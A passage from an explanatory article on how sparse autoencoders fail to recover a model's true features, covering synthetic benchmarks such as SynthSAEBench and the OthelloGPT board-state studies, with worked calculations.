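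Whether this lowers the loss depends on how rare the third feature is. Till gives no numbers, but suppose the directions are perpendicular, every feature has strength 1, and the loss is the squared error plus 0.1 times the sum of the latents' values. The pair latent then lowers the loss by about 0.056 each time the pair occurs, and the missing latent raises it by about 0.90 each time the third feature occurs. The wrong dictionary therefore has the lower average loss if the pair is more than about 16 times as common as the third feature. Language can easily meet this condition, because some words and topics are thousands of times more common than others.

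Lowering the penalty to 0.01 raises the ratio to about 170, but Sharkey and colleagues found that recovery also suffers when the penalty is too weak. Till doubts that there is always a setting that avoids both problems. Adding latents may not help either. A fourth latent could represent the third feature, but if the first two occur in varying proportions, it could instead represent another mixture of them. A reader of Till's post pointed out that an infinitely wide SAE with infinite data could have perfect reconstruction and perfect sparsity, presumably by giving every input its own latent.

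Till thinks this explains why Bricken and colleagues found more specific latents when they trained a wider SAE on a language model. Their SAE with 512 latents had one for "the" in mathematical prose. Their SAE with 16,384 latents had one for "the" in complex analysis and another for "the" in topology and abstract algebra. Bricken and colleagues suggested that the true features are finer still and that a small SAE summarises them. Till suggests instead that the model has separate features for "the", for mathematical prose and for topology, and that a wider SAE has room for more combinations of them. He proposes checking whether the direction for "the" in mathematical prose is roughly the sum of a direction for "the" and a direction for mathematical prose.

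### Four features in a plane

Three weeks later, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested the argument on data with known features. The data had four features, which we can think of as two colours (green and red) and two shapes (circle and square). Every input had exactly one colour and one shape, and the four combinations were equally common. They first trained a small network to compress these inputs into two hidden dimensions and reconstruct them, then trained SAEs on the hidden activations.

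Green and red never occur together, so the network can store them in opposite directions along one axis, and it stores the shapes the same way along the other. The paper describes this as a little surprising, because networks usually need sparse features before they use superposition, and here each feature is present on half of the inputs. The result is the plane with four directions from the previous section, where only the sparsity term separated the true dictionary from one turned by 45 degrees. The difference is that every input now contains two features instead of one.

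The SAEs learned the pairs. In the first experiment, the two features in an input always had the same strength, and only one of the five SAEs shown for the main setting had a latent for any true feature. The experiment also varied the learning rate and the penalty, and at every setting the SAE with the lowest loss had composed features. When the strengths varied independently, a few SAEs with a high learning rate and a low penalty learned true features, but others trained with the same settings learned pairs and had a lower loss.

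That last detail means that better optimisation would not have helped. Our own calculation, which is not from the post, shows why. It assumes ideal storage, with the four directions of length 1 along the axes, and gives every feature that is present a strength of 1. A green circle is then (1, 1). The true latents reconstruct it with values of 1 and 1, while a single latent for "green circle", pointing along (0.71, 0.71), reconstructs it with a value of 1.41. If green appears without a shape, the penalty is 1 for the true latents and 1.41 for the composed dictionary, as in the previous section, because the composed dictionary has to combine "green circle" and "green square".

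| Input | L1 cost with true latents | L1 cost with composed latents |
|---|---|---|
| A pair, such as a green circle | 2 | 1.41 |
| A single feature, such as green | 1 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, so the L1 cost decides between them (leaving aside the slight shrinkage that the penalty causes). If a share $p$ of the inputs has a single feature, the true latents cost $p+2(1-p)=2-p$ on average and the composed ones always cost $\sqrt2$. The true latents are cheaper when

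$$p>2-\sqrt2\approx0.59,$$

that is, when more than about 59% of inputs show a single feature. With pairs only, the composed dictionary is 29% cheaper.

When the features' strengths are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the average sparsity penalty for a pair is 0.94 with the composed latents and 1 with the true ones. This 6% difference is smaller than with equal strengths, and the threshold falls to about 22% single features. Yet Anders and colleagues found that SAEs learned the pairs more cleanly with independent strengths than with equal ones. They call this strange, and the calculation doesn't explain it.

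Learning the pairs may not have been a mistake. If a colour never appears without a shape, the data can be described either by the researcher's four features or by the four pairs. Anders and colleagues concede that the pairs are probably a more natural basis than the features they call true, at least when the features are equally strong. The network that produced the activations has a separate input, and so a separate direction in its weights, for each colour and shape. But an SAE receives only the activations, which give no reason to prefer the researcher's description.

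### When most inputs show one feature

A repeat of the test therefore included some inputs that contained only a colour or only a shape. In the reported version, these made up 75% of the data, so green alone was three times as common as any particular pair. The strengths again varied independently. More of the lowest-loss SAEs now found the true features, but many still learned pairs, and no learning rate or penalty was reliably better than the others.

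By the calculation above, the true dictionary should have a lower sparsity penalty than the pairs at 75%: 1.25 against 1.41 with equal strengths, and 0.63 against 0.77 with independent ones. The sparsity argument therefore can't explain these misses by itself. Training may have stopped at a solution that was not the best, or a strong penalty may have made it worthwhile to give up some reconstruction. The network may also have stored the features less neatly than the calculation assumes. Training is the more likely explanation, because the features would have to be stored with a lot of distortion. With equal strengths and directions of equal length, the angle between the colour and shape axes would have to shrink from 90 degrees to below about 34 degrees before the pairs had the lower penalty again.

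Anders and colleagues note that the case of two colours and two shapes is also special because it has as many pairs as features. With ten of each, there would be 20 features and 100 pairs. An SAE with 20 latents couldn't have one for every pair, and they expect it to find the true features. But an SAE with 100 latents could have one for every pair, and each pair would still have a sparsity penalty of 1.41 instead of 2. So it is the SAE's limited width that keeps it from learning the pairs, and researchers who widen a dictionary to catch rare features also make room for more pairs.

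### A penalty on similar directions

Till proposed adding a term to the loss that penalises similar decoder directions. A latent for "green circle" has a cosine of 0.71 with a latent for "green", so a dictionary that contains both would incur the penalty. A reader of the post tried a variant on a one-layer language model, using an SAE with 8,192 latents. The reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828 at nearly the same L0, but this trial could not show whether the directions had moved closer to the model's true features.

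Anders and colleagues first penalised the average cosine between decoder directions, but this didn't help. The four composed latents are at right angles or opposite to each other, like the four true ones, so the penalty is the same for both dictionaries.

They also tried Till's formula, the average of the absolute cosines. The SAEs then either learned the same pairs or ended up with two latents pointing the same way. A duplicate has absolute cosines of 1, 0 and 0 with the other three latents, which sum to 1. To reach a more useful direction, it has to pass through 45 degrees, where the three values are 0.71 each and sum to 2.12, so the penalty rises along the way. The formula also penalizes opposites as much as duplicates, since both have an absolute cosine of 1, and this toy network needs opposites.

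As the authors say, the remedy may still work for larger models. In Till's example, the composed latent exists alongside latents for its parts, so the penalty would at least push in the right direction.

### Too few latents

Sparsity isn't needed for a latent to go wrong. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained SAEs with a single latent on data with two features. The features were perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions and always had strength 1. With only one latent, the best outcome would be for it to represent the more common feature and ignore the other. What it learned depended on how the two occurred together:

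| How the second feature occurs | What the latent learned |
|---|---|
| Independently of the first | The first feature alone |
| Only when the first is present | The first plus some of the second |
| More often when the first is present | The first plus some of the second, unless the L1 penalty was high |
| Less often when the first is present | The first minus some of the second |

The authors call this mixing feature hedging. When the latent fires, the second feature becomes more or less likely, and the SAE can lower its average error by adding the expected amount. If the features are independent there is nothing to add, because the decoder bias already supplies the average. (In that experiment the bias pointed along the second feature with length 0.2, which was exactly how often that feature occurred.)

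The case where the second feature needs the first is simple enough to solve by hand. The first feature occurs alone on 20% of inputs, and both occur on 5%. Ignore the bias and the penalty, and let the latent have length 1 and lie at an angle $\theta$ from the first feature towards the second. The SAE reconstructs the part of each activation that lies along the latent, and the rest is error. The error is $\sin^2\theta$ for the first feature alone and $2-(\cos\theta+\sin\theta)^2=1-\sin2\theta$ for both, so the expected loss is

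$$0.2\,\sin^2\theta+0.05\,(1-\sin2\theta).$$

The loss is 0.05 at $\theta=0$, where the latent is exactly the first feature. It is lowest, at 0.038, when $\theta$ is about 13 degrees and the latent contains 0.24 times as much of the second feature as of the first. The ratio in the trained SAE was also about a quarter. Chanin and colleagues plot similar loss curves for two other sets of probabilities, and in both the loss is lowest for a mixture.

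A stronger L1 penalty removes hedging only for features that are positively correlated but can occur apart. For these features, mixing in the second feature makes the latent fire on extra inputs, which the penalty discourages. If the second feature never occurs without the first, the latent fires on the same inputs whether or not the two are mixed. Mixing in a negative component of the second feature doesn't make the latent fire more often either.

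Hedging is easy to confuse with feature absorption. *A Is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes absorption as a latent failing to fire where it apparently should, because a more specific latent fires instead. The sparsity term causes absorption, while the reconstruction term causes hedging. Widening an SAE reduces hedging but makes absorption worse, and narrowing it does the reverse.

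Matryoshka SAEs make the same trade-off. Their nested losses protect general latents from absorption but make the first part of the dictionary a very narrow SAE. When Chanin and colleagues weighted the first part's loss by 0.25 on a toy dataset with one general feature and three specific ones, the two errors nearly cancelled. They don't expect one weight to work for every feature of a language model, but a milder weighting improved most of their scores on Gemma-2-2b, a Google language model with about 2 billion parameters.

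### Hedging in a language model

Nobody has the true features of Gemma, so Chanin and colleagues looked for a trace that hedging should leave. If an old latent contains some of a feature that has no latent of its own, then adding a latent for that feature should draw the component out of the old one. They trained an SAE on 250 million tokens, added 64 latents and trained it on 250 million more. For comparison, they continued training the original SAE on the same tokens without adding latents. With $\delta_i$ for the difference between the two versions of old latent $i$'s decoder direction, they define the hedging degree as

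$$h=\frac1L\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\|\text{Proj}(\delta_i,W_{\text{new}})\|-\|\text{Proj}(\delta_i,W_{\text{rand}})\|\Big),$$

where $\text{Proj}$ takes the part of $\delta_i$ that lies in the space spanned by the 64 new directions, or by 64 random ones. A positive value means that the old latents changed along the new ones more than chance would explain.

The hedging degree was by far the highest in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell as the SAEs grew but was still above zero at 65,536 latents, the largest size they tried. In a separate case study, they added one latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents. The new latent responded to stylesheet links in HTML. The existing latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an attribute used mainly to link stylesheets but also other files. The toy experiments predict hedging between general and specific features like these.

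This is reasonable evidence that hedging happens in language models, but weaker evidence of how much damage it does. $h$ measures how far the old directions move when the SAE grows, and nobody knows how far they still are from the right ones.

### Too few active latents

An SAE can have enough latents but be allowed to use too few of them on each input. *Sparse but Wrong*, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, studies what happens when the SAE's L0 is below the true L0, the average number of features present per input. Their smallest example has five perpendicular features, each present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. The first feature is positively correlated with each of the other four, which are otherwise uncorrelated with one another.

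A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features. An SAE that started from the correct dictionary and was trained with an L0 of 1.8 mixed some of the first feature into its latents for each of the other four. This was not because training failed to find the correct dictionary, since the SAE started there. When the correlations were negative, the latents picked up a negative amount of the first feature, and with no correlation, they did not mix features.

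This happens because a correct dictionary reconstructs badly when it can't use enough of its latents. In a larger example with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE built from the true directions but limited to an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 4.88. An SAE trained at the same L0 had an error of 2.73, with features mixed into every latent. At an L0 of 1 or 2, trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the correct one, although their latents barely resembled the true features.

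The paper also proves that the correct dictionary does not give the lowest error in such cases. In its worked example, the SAE has two latents, but only one can fire on each input. The first feature occurs alone on 40% of inputs, and both features occur on another 40%. With the true directions, the SAE misses the second feature whenever both occur, for an expected error of 0.4. Turning the first latent partly towards the second feature, to (0.83, 0.55), lowers the expected error to 0.154.

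A better dictionary exists for this example, though the paper does not mention it. If one latent points along the first feature and the other along the sum of the two, a single latent can reconstruct each input with zero error. The second latent is a composed feature, as in Till's argument. Merging and mixing both compensate for the same shortage of active latents, and merging does so better when there are enough spare latents.

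A second theorem extends the result to any number of features. If some inputs contain more features than the number of latents the SAE may use, adding a small positive mixture to the correct dictionary always lowers the loss. But the proof assumes an SAE without a bias, and the theorem would imply positive mixing even for features that rarely occur together. In the experiments, mixing was negative for such features and absent for uncorrelated ones. The learned bias probably accounts for the difference, as it did in the single-latent SAEs.

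These results undermine the common practice of comparing SAEs by plotting reconstruction against L0 and preferring the design with the higher curve. Below the true L0, this practice would lead researchers to reject a perfect SAE. Chen and colleagues report that their algorithm matches the best trade-off between reconstruction and L0 on language models, but that is therefore not evidence that it finds the right directions.

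Setting L0 too high also does harm, but the harm is more limited. In the larger example, many latents were still correct at an L0 of 18. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, one of the paper's precursors, describes a toy SAE trained with a low-L0 loss and a high-L0 loss at the same time. When the two losses were suitably balanced, the SAE recovered the true features, apparently because each loss prevented the errors that the other typically causes.

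### Looking for the right L0

The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a diagnostic that needs only the decoder and some activations. If the latents are correct, most should barely overlap with a typical input, but if they are mixtures, many will overlap with it. The researcher subtracts the decoder bias from a batch of $B$ activations, projects them onto every decoder direction, sorts all the results from largest to smallest, and takes the value at position $nB$. The number $n$ must be well above any plausible L0, and about half the number of latents worked best on language models. In the 50-feature example, this value was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

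A simpler alternative is the mean absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions. If several latents each contain 0.3 of the same extra feature, the cosine between any two of them rises by 0.09. This metric also worked in the toy models, including one where 50 features shared 40 dimensions. It was lowest at roughly the true L0.

A low mean cosine doesn't prove that the dictionary is right. For SAEs with only 25 latents trained on the 50 features, it was lowest at an L0 of about 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features present at once. The latents were at their best there but still mixed, because the SAE was too narrow. The mean cosine also wouldn't reveal the error that Anders and colleagues found, since their composed latents have the same angles between them as the true features.

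SAEs with 32,768 latents were trained on Gemma-2-2b at many values of L0. In layer 12, the projection measure was lowest at an L0 of about 200 to 250 for BatchTopK SAEs. JumpReLU SAEs had a clear minimum in the same range only when $n$ was 16,000, about half the dictionary. In layer 5, the curve had a long, shallow stretch instead of a sharp minimum, so the elbow was used instead. The elbow is the point just before the measure rises steeply as L0 falls, and it was at an L0 of about 200.

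They compared this with sparse probing, in which a linear probe tries to predict a labelled concept from only a few latents. On a benchmark of more than 100 such tasks, the SAEs near the elbow did best. The same was true in the one layer of Llama-3.2-1b for which they show the curve, again at an L0 of about 200. Since the two measures have little to do with each other, their agreement is evidence that the result is not a quirk of the diagnostic. However, researchers chose the concepts in the probing tasks, so the agreement shows that these SAEs suit those concepts best, not that Gemma has 200 active features.

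There may also be no single right L0. In layer 12, the distribution of projections had a narrower peak around zero at an L0 of 750 than at 200, but also a large hump of high values. The authors suspect that some latents were getting cleaner while others were getting worse, which would mean the L0 was too low for some and too high for others. A separate threshold for each latent, as in JumpReLU, could help, and JumpReLU SAEs did hold up much better than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0.

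The practical warning is clearer for low L0 values, where the diagnostic and the probing scores both got worse. Most of the public SAEs surveyed on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring SAE latents, have an L0 below 100.

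## Synthetic tests at a realistic scale

The synthetic datasets described so far contained at most 512 true features, and often only a handful. SAEs for language models have tens of thousands of latents, often 32 or more for each dimension of the activations. Two studies from 2026 use synthetic data closer to that scale. Both find that most SAEs fall well short of recovering the true dictionary, but their results differ on which design recovers it best.

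### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the true features. Each feature turned on independently of the others, with a strength usually close to 1, and about 20 were present at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so their width and sparsity matched the data.

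In one version of the data, every feature is equally common. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. Yet these last three SAEs explained about 67% of the variance, which many researchers would consider fairly good.

The other version has a long tail of rare features, like the latents of language-model SAEs. The most common features appear on about 1 input in 16 and the rarest on about 1 in 316,000. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, but all four explained about 71% of the variance.

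Features are much harder to recover from these data than from those of Sharkey and colleagues in 2022. By the rough measure $K\ln(N/K)$, recovery takes about 101 dimensions, and these data have 100. The 2022 data had 11 times as many dimensions as needed by this measure.

TopK's success is odd. The number of features present varies between inputs, typically from about 15 to 25, so BatchTopK's flexible limit should suit the data better than TopK's fixed limit of 20. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a hard limit on every input leaves training less room to find alternative solutions, which is plausible, but they don't test it.

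### How a wrong dictionary explains two thirds of the variance

With equal frequencies, part of the answer is that 3,200 directions cover a 100-dimensional space quite densely. A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how far this goes. Take 3,200 completely random latents and one activation. Most of the latents have a cosine within 0.1 of zero with the activation, but the best 20 have cosines of about 0.275. If we add those 20 together, their components along the activation sum to about 5.5. Their other components point in unrelated directions and partly cancel, leaving a length of about 4.3. After rescaling, the sum explains about

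$$\frac{5.5^2}{5.5^2+4.3^2}\approx0.62$$

of the variance, although the latents have learned nothing.

By a similar estimate, the true directions would reach an explained variance of only about 0.7 with the same one-step encoder. When 20 features are present, interference shifts each readout by about 0.5, and more than 50 of the absent features get a readout above 1. The encoder therefore often picks the wrong latents even when the dictionary is right. Because a random dictionary and the true one would have similar scores, an explained variance of 0.67 is almost no evidence of which one an SAE resembles.

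When the frequencies have a long tail, an SAE can also do well by learning only the common features. Korznikov and colleagues spread the firing probabilities evenly on a logarithmic scale, over 4.3 powers of ten. The most common share $q$ of the features then produces this share of all firings:

$$\frac{1-10^{-4.3q}}{1-10^{-4.3}}.$$

For $q=0.09$ this is 0.59, so the most common 9% of the features account for about 59% of all firings. (The paper doesn't give this figure, but it follows from the distribution.) Almost all the features that the SAEs recovered were among the most common, although Matryoshka missed a few of these and recovered some of medium frequency instead.

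The most common 43% of features account for nearly 99% of firings. TopK's score of 43% is therefore better than it sounds for typical inputs, but not for finding a rare feature. Learning the remaining 57% would do little to reduce an SAE's loss.

### How SynthSAEBench builds an activation

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed SynthSAEBench to replace the small custom datasets that most papers on new SAE designs rely on. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 present at a time. To make one activation, the program goes through these steps:

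1. It draws a number for each feature from a normal distribution and turns the feature on if the number is above a threshold. Common features have low thresholds. The numbers are slightly correlated, so some features tend to turn on together.
2. It draws a strength for each feature that is on, with an average between 4 and 5.
3. It applies a hierarchy. Of the features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, in which each parent has four children and each tree has three levels below its root. The program turns off every child whose parent is off, and if several children of one parent are on, it keeps one at random. It also scales a child's strength with its parent's.
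4. It multiplies each direction by its feature's strength, adds up the results and adds a fixed offset.

The hierarchy imitates concepts such as "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever". Turning children off when their parent is absent would make them rarer than intended, so the program raises their chances beforehand. If a child should appear on 1% of inputs and its parent appears on 10%, the program sets the child's initial chance to 10% rather than 1% (plus a correction for its siblings).

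The settings that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give imply very weak correlations in the first step, typically only about 0.05 between the normal draws, positive or negative. Most of the dependence between features therefore comes from the trees. The authors suspect this too, because changing the strength of the correlations had less effect than changing the amount of superposition.

They estimate that the directions overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2b. On average, each direction has a cosine of 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. The calculated average for the 100-dimensional data of Korznikov and colleagues is about 0.36.

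### A dictionary that is too narrow on purpose

The benchmark's standard SAE has only 4,096 latents for the 16,384 features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this width because an SAE trained on a language model is almost certainly narrower than the model's unknown dictionary. They know that a narrow SAE encourages hedging, which they regard as the problem that new designs should solve.

An SAE this narrow would have an MCC of 1 if it learned 4,096 of the true directions perfectly, but the reconstruction loss doesn't favour such an SAE. In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, a 2026 post about raising scores on the benchmark, Chanin describes training a decoder of this width on the true feature strengths, which removes all encoder errors. Its MCC was still only about 0.87. Unless the loss changes, 0.87 is a more realistic target than 1.

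### Better matches from worse reconstruction

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE at L0 values from 15 to 45. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best, with an MCC of up to 0.78 and an F1 of up to 0.88, even though they reconstructed the activations poorly. JumpReLU and BatchTopK scored similarly and ranked in the middle on most measures. Raising L0 increased recall but lowered precision. No SAE came close to a perfect F1 at any setting.

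Linear probes reached a mean F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the SAEs missed information that linear probes could recover.

The test's design may have favored the Matryoshka SAE. Its first three prefixes contain 128, 512 and 2,048 latents, exactly matching the number of features in the first three levels of the trees. It also had a loss specially adapted to revive dead latents. But it still led on deeper trees with two children per parent, so the matching sizes can't fully explain its lead.

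### Matching Pursuit and overlap noise

The Matching Pursuit SAE had the opposite result. It reconstructed activations best but matched the true features poorly. It has no separate encoder, and instead finds the latent with the largest dot product with the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder, for $k$ rounds in total.

Matching Pursuit should help with overlapping features. In the triangle from the earlier sections, a one-step encoder read strengths of 2, 1 and 0 as 1.5, 0 and 0. Matching Pursuit also starts with 1.5 for the first feature, but after subtracting that contribution, it finds 0.75 of the second feature in the remainder. Further rounds bring the values closer to 2 and 1.

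The Matching Pursuit SAE's extra flexibility did harm on SynthSAEBench. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features fixed. With fewer dimensions, the feature directions overlap more. The other SAEs then explained less of the variance, while the Matching Pursuit SAE explained more, even though its MCC and F1 fell. The authors conclude that it uses chance overlaps to improve its reconstruction without learning the features.

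The size of the effect is unsurprising. On the 100-dimensional data above, searching 3,200 random directions this way would remove about 12% of the remaining squared length per round. After 20 rounds, the search would explain roughly 90% of the variance, compared with about 62% for the one-step encoder.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* seemed to suggest the opposite, since methods that solved for each input separately learned better dictionaries than SAEs did. The narrow dictionary width on SynthSAEBench may explain some of the difference. Three quarters of the features there have no latent of their own, so the per-input search always has some leftover signal to fit.

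A little searching by the encoder may still be useful. One of the improvements in *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* is an encoder that refines its first estimate over a few rounds. With more than three rounds, explained variance went up, but the latents no longer tracked the true features well.

### Two conflicting rankings

Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench. They measured recovery by MMCS, with these results:

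| Design | Explained variance, k = 20 | MMCS, k = 20 | Explained variance, k = 100 | MMCS, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

The other study didn't include plain TopK, so TopK's lead doesn't contradict its results. But Matryoshka now ranks last on the same benchmark where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found it best.

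The two tests probably used SAEs of different widths. Korznikov and colleagues don't give theirs, but TopK's MMCS of 0.825 suggests it had many more than 4,096 latents. MMCS averages over all 16,384 true features, so an SAE with 4,096 perfectly correct latents would score only about 0.35, because the other 12,288 features would have no close match. Even if each latent were an even mixture of four features, the score would be only about 0.5 or slightly higher. TopK could have scored 0.825 at that width only if the average left out some of the features.

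A difference in width makes the numbers hard to compare, but it doesn't obviously explain Matryoshka's fall. Wider SAEs show more absorption, which Matryoshka SAEs are supposed to reduce.

Training is a more likely cause. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjusted the JumpReLU settings for synthetic data and used the adapted loss for Matryoshka, which otherwise had many dead latents at low L0. Korznikov and colleagues reused the settings from their own synthetic experiment. They also tested only two L0 values, 20 and 100, one below and one above the true value of 34. Training all five designs and plain TopK with the same width, L0 and procedure would settle much of this.

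The features in the original 100-dimensional data also have no hierarchy, so a design that learns general concepts first gains nothing from doing so.

### Does failure on toy data predict failure on language models?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower-bound test. SAEs are based on the assumption that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, which is true in SynthSAEBench but may be false in a language model. They argue that an SAE that fails on the benchmark is therefore unlikely to work on a language model. Korznikov and colleagues similarly expect more realistic data to be harder, since three of their four SAE designs fail even on independent features.

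That holds only if the synthetic data are easier in every way that matters, and linearity is just one of those ways. In a language model, features that occur together might have directions that barely overlap, but random directions aren't arranged like this. The second study's results also count against the idea that realism always makes recovery harder. Long-tailed frequencies are more realistic than equal ones, and they raised BatchTopK's recovery from about 0.1% to at least 7%, while reducing TopK's by more than half. On SynthSAEBench, more variable feature strengths raised every design's MCC but lowered its F1.

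A failure also counts only against the SAEs researchers have tried. In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, Chanin had Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, look for changes that would raise the benchmark scores. Within about two days, the best F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.97 and the MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. Chanin had thought such an F1 impossible for an SAE on this benchmark. A reader of the post reported an F1 of 0.989 with another method, which would be higher than the linear probes' F1.

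The argument is stronger as a reply to a common defence of SAEs, that they may do badly on a language model because some of the model's features aren't linear. The synthetic features are linear and SAEs still miss many of them, so nonlinear features aren't needed to explain a failure. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso go further and blame the SAEs and their training rather than the linear representation hypothesis. Their data can't establish that for a language model, where both could be at fault.

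### Five patterns shared with language models

The case for transfer rests mostly on five patterns that researchers had already seen in language-model SAEs and that also appear on SynthSAEBench:

- Matryoshka SAEs do well on tests of their latents despite poor reconstruction.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well and do poorly on those tests.
- Supervised probes detect concepts better than SAE latents do.
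- A higher L0 gives more recall and less precision.
- JumpReLU and BatchTopK perform about equally well.

Some of these patterns are weak evidence because almost any dataset would produce them. If more latents fire on each input, they will usually produce more true positives and more false positives. A probe trained with labels for a concept has an advantage over a latent trained without them. The first two patterns are more informative, since designs that reconstruct better could easily have matched features better too. They suggest that language models share something with the benchmark, perhaps a hierarchy of features.

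SAE designs may also rank differently on synthetic data than on language models. In the runs by Korznikov and colleagues, TopK recovered features far better than BatchTopK on SynthSAEBench, but researchers generally count BatchTopK, not TopK, among the best designs for language models. Korznikov and colleagues call TopK's advantage an artefact of the simplified data, because TopK SAEs with parts frozen at random values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on Gemma. That result shows that the scores can't separate the two, but it doesn't show how many of Gemma's features TopK recovered.

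The comparison also depends on how good the language-model tests are. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) finds serious faults in SAEBench, the main suite. One SAEBench test, Spurious Correlation Removal, measures how well researchers can remove a bias from a probe by switching off latents. On synthetic data, 11 of 35 trained SAEs scored higher on this test than a perfect SAE. Scores on another test, Targeted Probe Perturbation, often fell as an SAE trained for longer.

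Sparse probing did better, with a rank correlation with MCC of between 0.48 and 0.87 on concepts the SAE had room to represent at least in part. This makes the agreement about Matryoshka SAEs more credible where it is based on probing. But Chanin measured that correlation on SynthSAEBench itself, so using it to show that SynthSAEBench resembles a language model would be circular.

The patterns were also known in advance. A stronger test would be to first find an improvement on synthetic data, then check whether it helps on a language model. Chanin tried this with the changes Claude found, and the results so far are mixed. The refined encoder seemed to break on language models at the step size that worked on the benchmark, and at smaller step sizes its effect was hard to tell from noise. Chanin suspects some of the changes fit this synthetic dataset too closely. He thinks others will carry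 over to language models, but estimates that testing one change properly can cost more than $1,000 in computing.

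## OthelloGPT: 9 of 180 board features

A board game is a middle case between synthetic data and language. The network has to learn how to represent the game, but the researcher knows the exact position behind every activation, and so has a natural list of features to score an SAE against. That list may be wrong, because the network may divide a position into different parts than a person would. Most of the debate about this has been over OthelloGPT, a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that predicts moves in Othello.

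### A model trained only on moves

Othello is a two-player game on an 8×8 board, played with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. The game starts with four discs in the centre. Each disc a player places must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between it and another of the player's own discs. The player then flips the trapped discs, so a disc can change colour many times in one game.

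*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained an eight-layer transformer with 512-dimensional activations on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Its input is a list of the squares played, such as C5 or F4, with no board, colours or rules. The vocabulary has 60 squares because the four central ones are filled at the start. The model is trained to predict the next move, and because the moves are random, the best prediction gives every legal move the same probability.

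On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain this, because Li and colleagues also trained a model on data that excluded one of the four possible opening moves, and therefore a quarter of all games, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

### "Mine" and "yours" instead of black and white

The legal moves depend on the whole board, so Li and colleagues looked for the board state in the activations by training probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes did badly at every layer, with error rates not much lower than the roughly 27% they had on a network with random weights. Two-layer nonlinear probes did very well. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

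Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same network but relabeled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, a linear probe could decode the board almost perfectly.

| Probe | Labels | Lowest error, Li and colleagues | Lowest error, Nanda and colleagues |
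|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Empty, black, white | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Nonlinear | Empty, black, white | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | Empty, mine, yours | – | 0.4% |

A two-number example shows how both results can be true. Suppose an activation contains one number for the disc's owner (1 for mine, −1 for yours) and another for whose turn it is (1 for black, −1 for white). The disc is black at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the black points from the white ones, so a linear probe can't recover the colour, but a nonlinear probe can do so from whether the two signs match.

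The linear black/white probes picked up almost no information about colour. About 53% of squares are empty on average, so a probe that identified every empty square and assigned colours at random to the rest would be right about 76% of the time, close to what these probes achieved. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) makes a similar comparison with a probe that receives only a record of who placed a disc where, ignoring all flips. For black and white, this probe was 76.8% accurate, slightly better than the 74.5% for a probe on the network's activations. For mine and yours, the probe on the activations was 98.6% accurate and the probe on the record only 80.8%.

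Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these directions. They added a probe direction to the activations to turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 when they left the activations alone. So the model's output depends on the "mine" and "yours" directions.

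Black and white correctly describe the discs on an Othello board, but these labels misled researchers about the network. Nanda and colleagues describe the danger as "projecting our preconceptions". In hindsight, their own labels, "mine" and "yours", suit the task better because they make the rule for a legal move the same for both players. An SAE's score also depends on the labels used, so a dictionary that perfectly separated mine from yours would look like a failure to someone checking it against black and white.

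### Where the 180 targets come from

In March 2024 Robert Huben, posting as Robert_AIZI, tested whether an SAE would find the board state without labels. He trained his own OthelloGPT with the same architecture, then linear probes to define the target features, then an SAE. The probes and the SAE both used layer 6 activations, excluding the first and last few moves of each game.

For each of the 64 squares, the probe gives three scores, $a$, $b$ and $c$, for empty, own and enemy. Only the differences between them affect the classification, so Huben built a separate detector for each state by subtracting the average of the other two scores. The detector for "empty" is

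$$a-\tfrac12(b+c).$$

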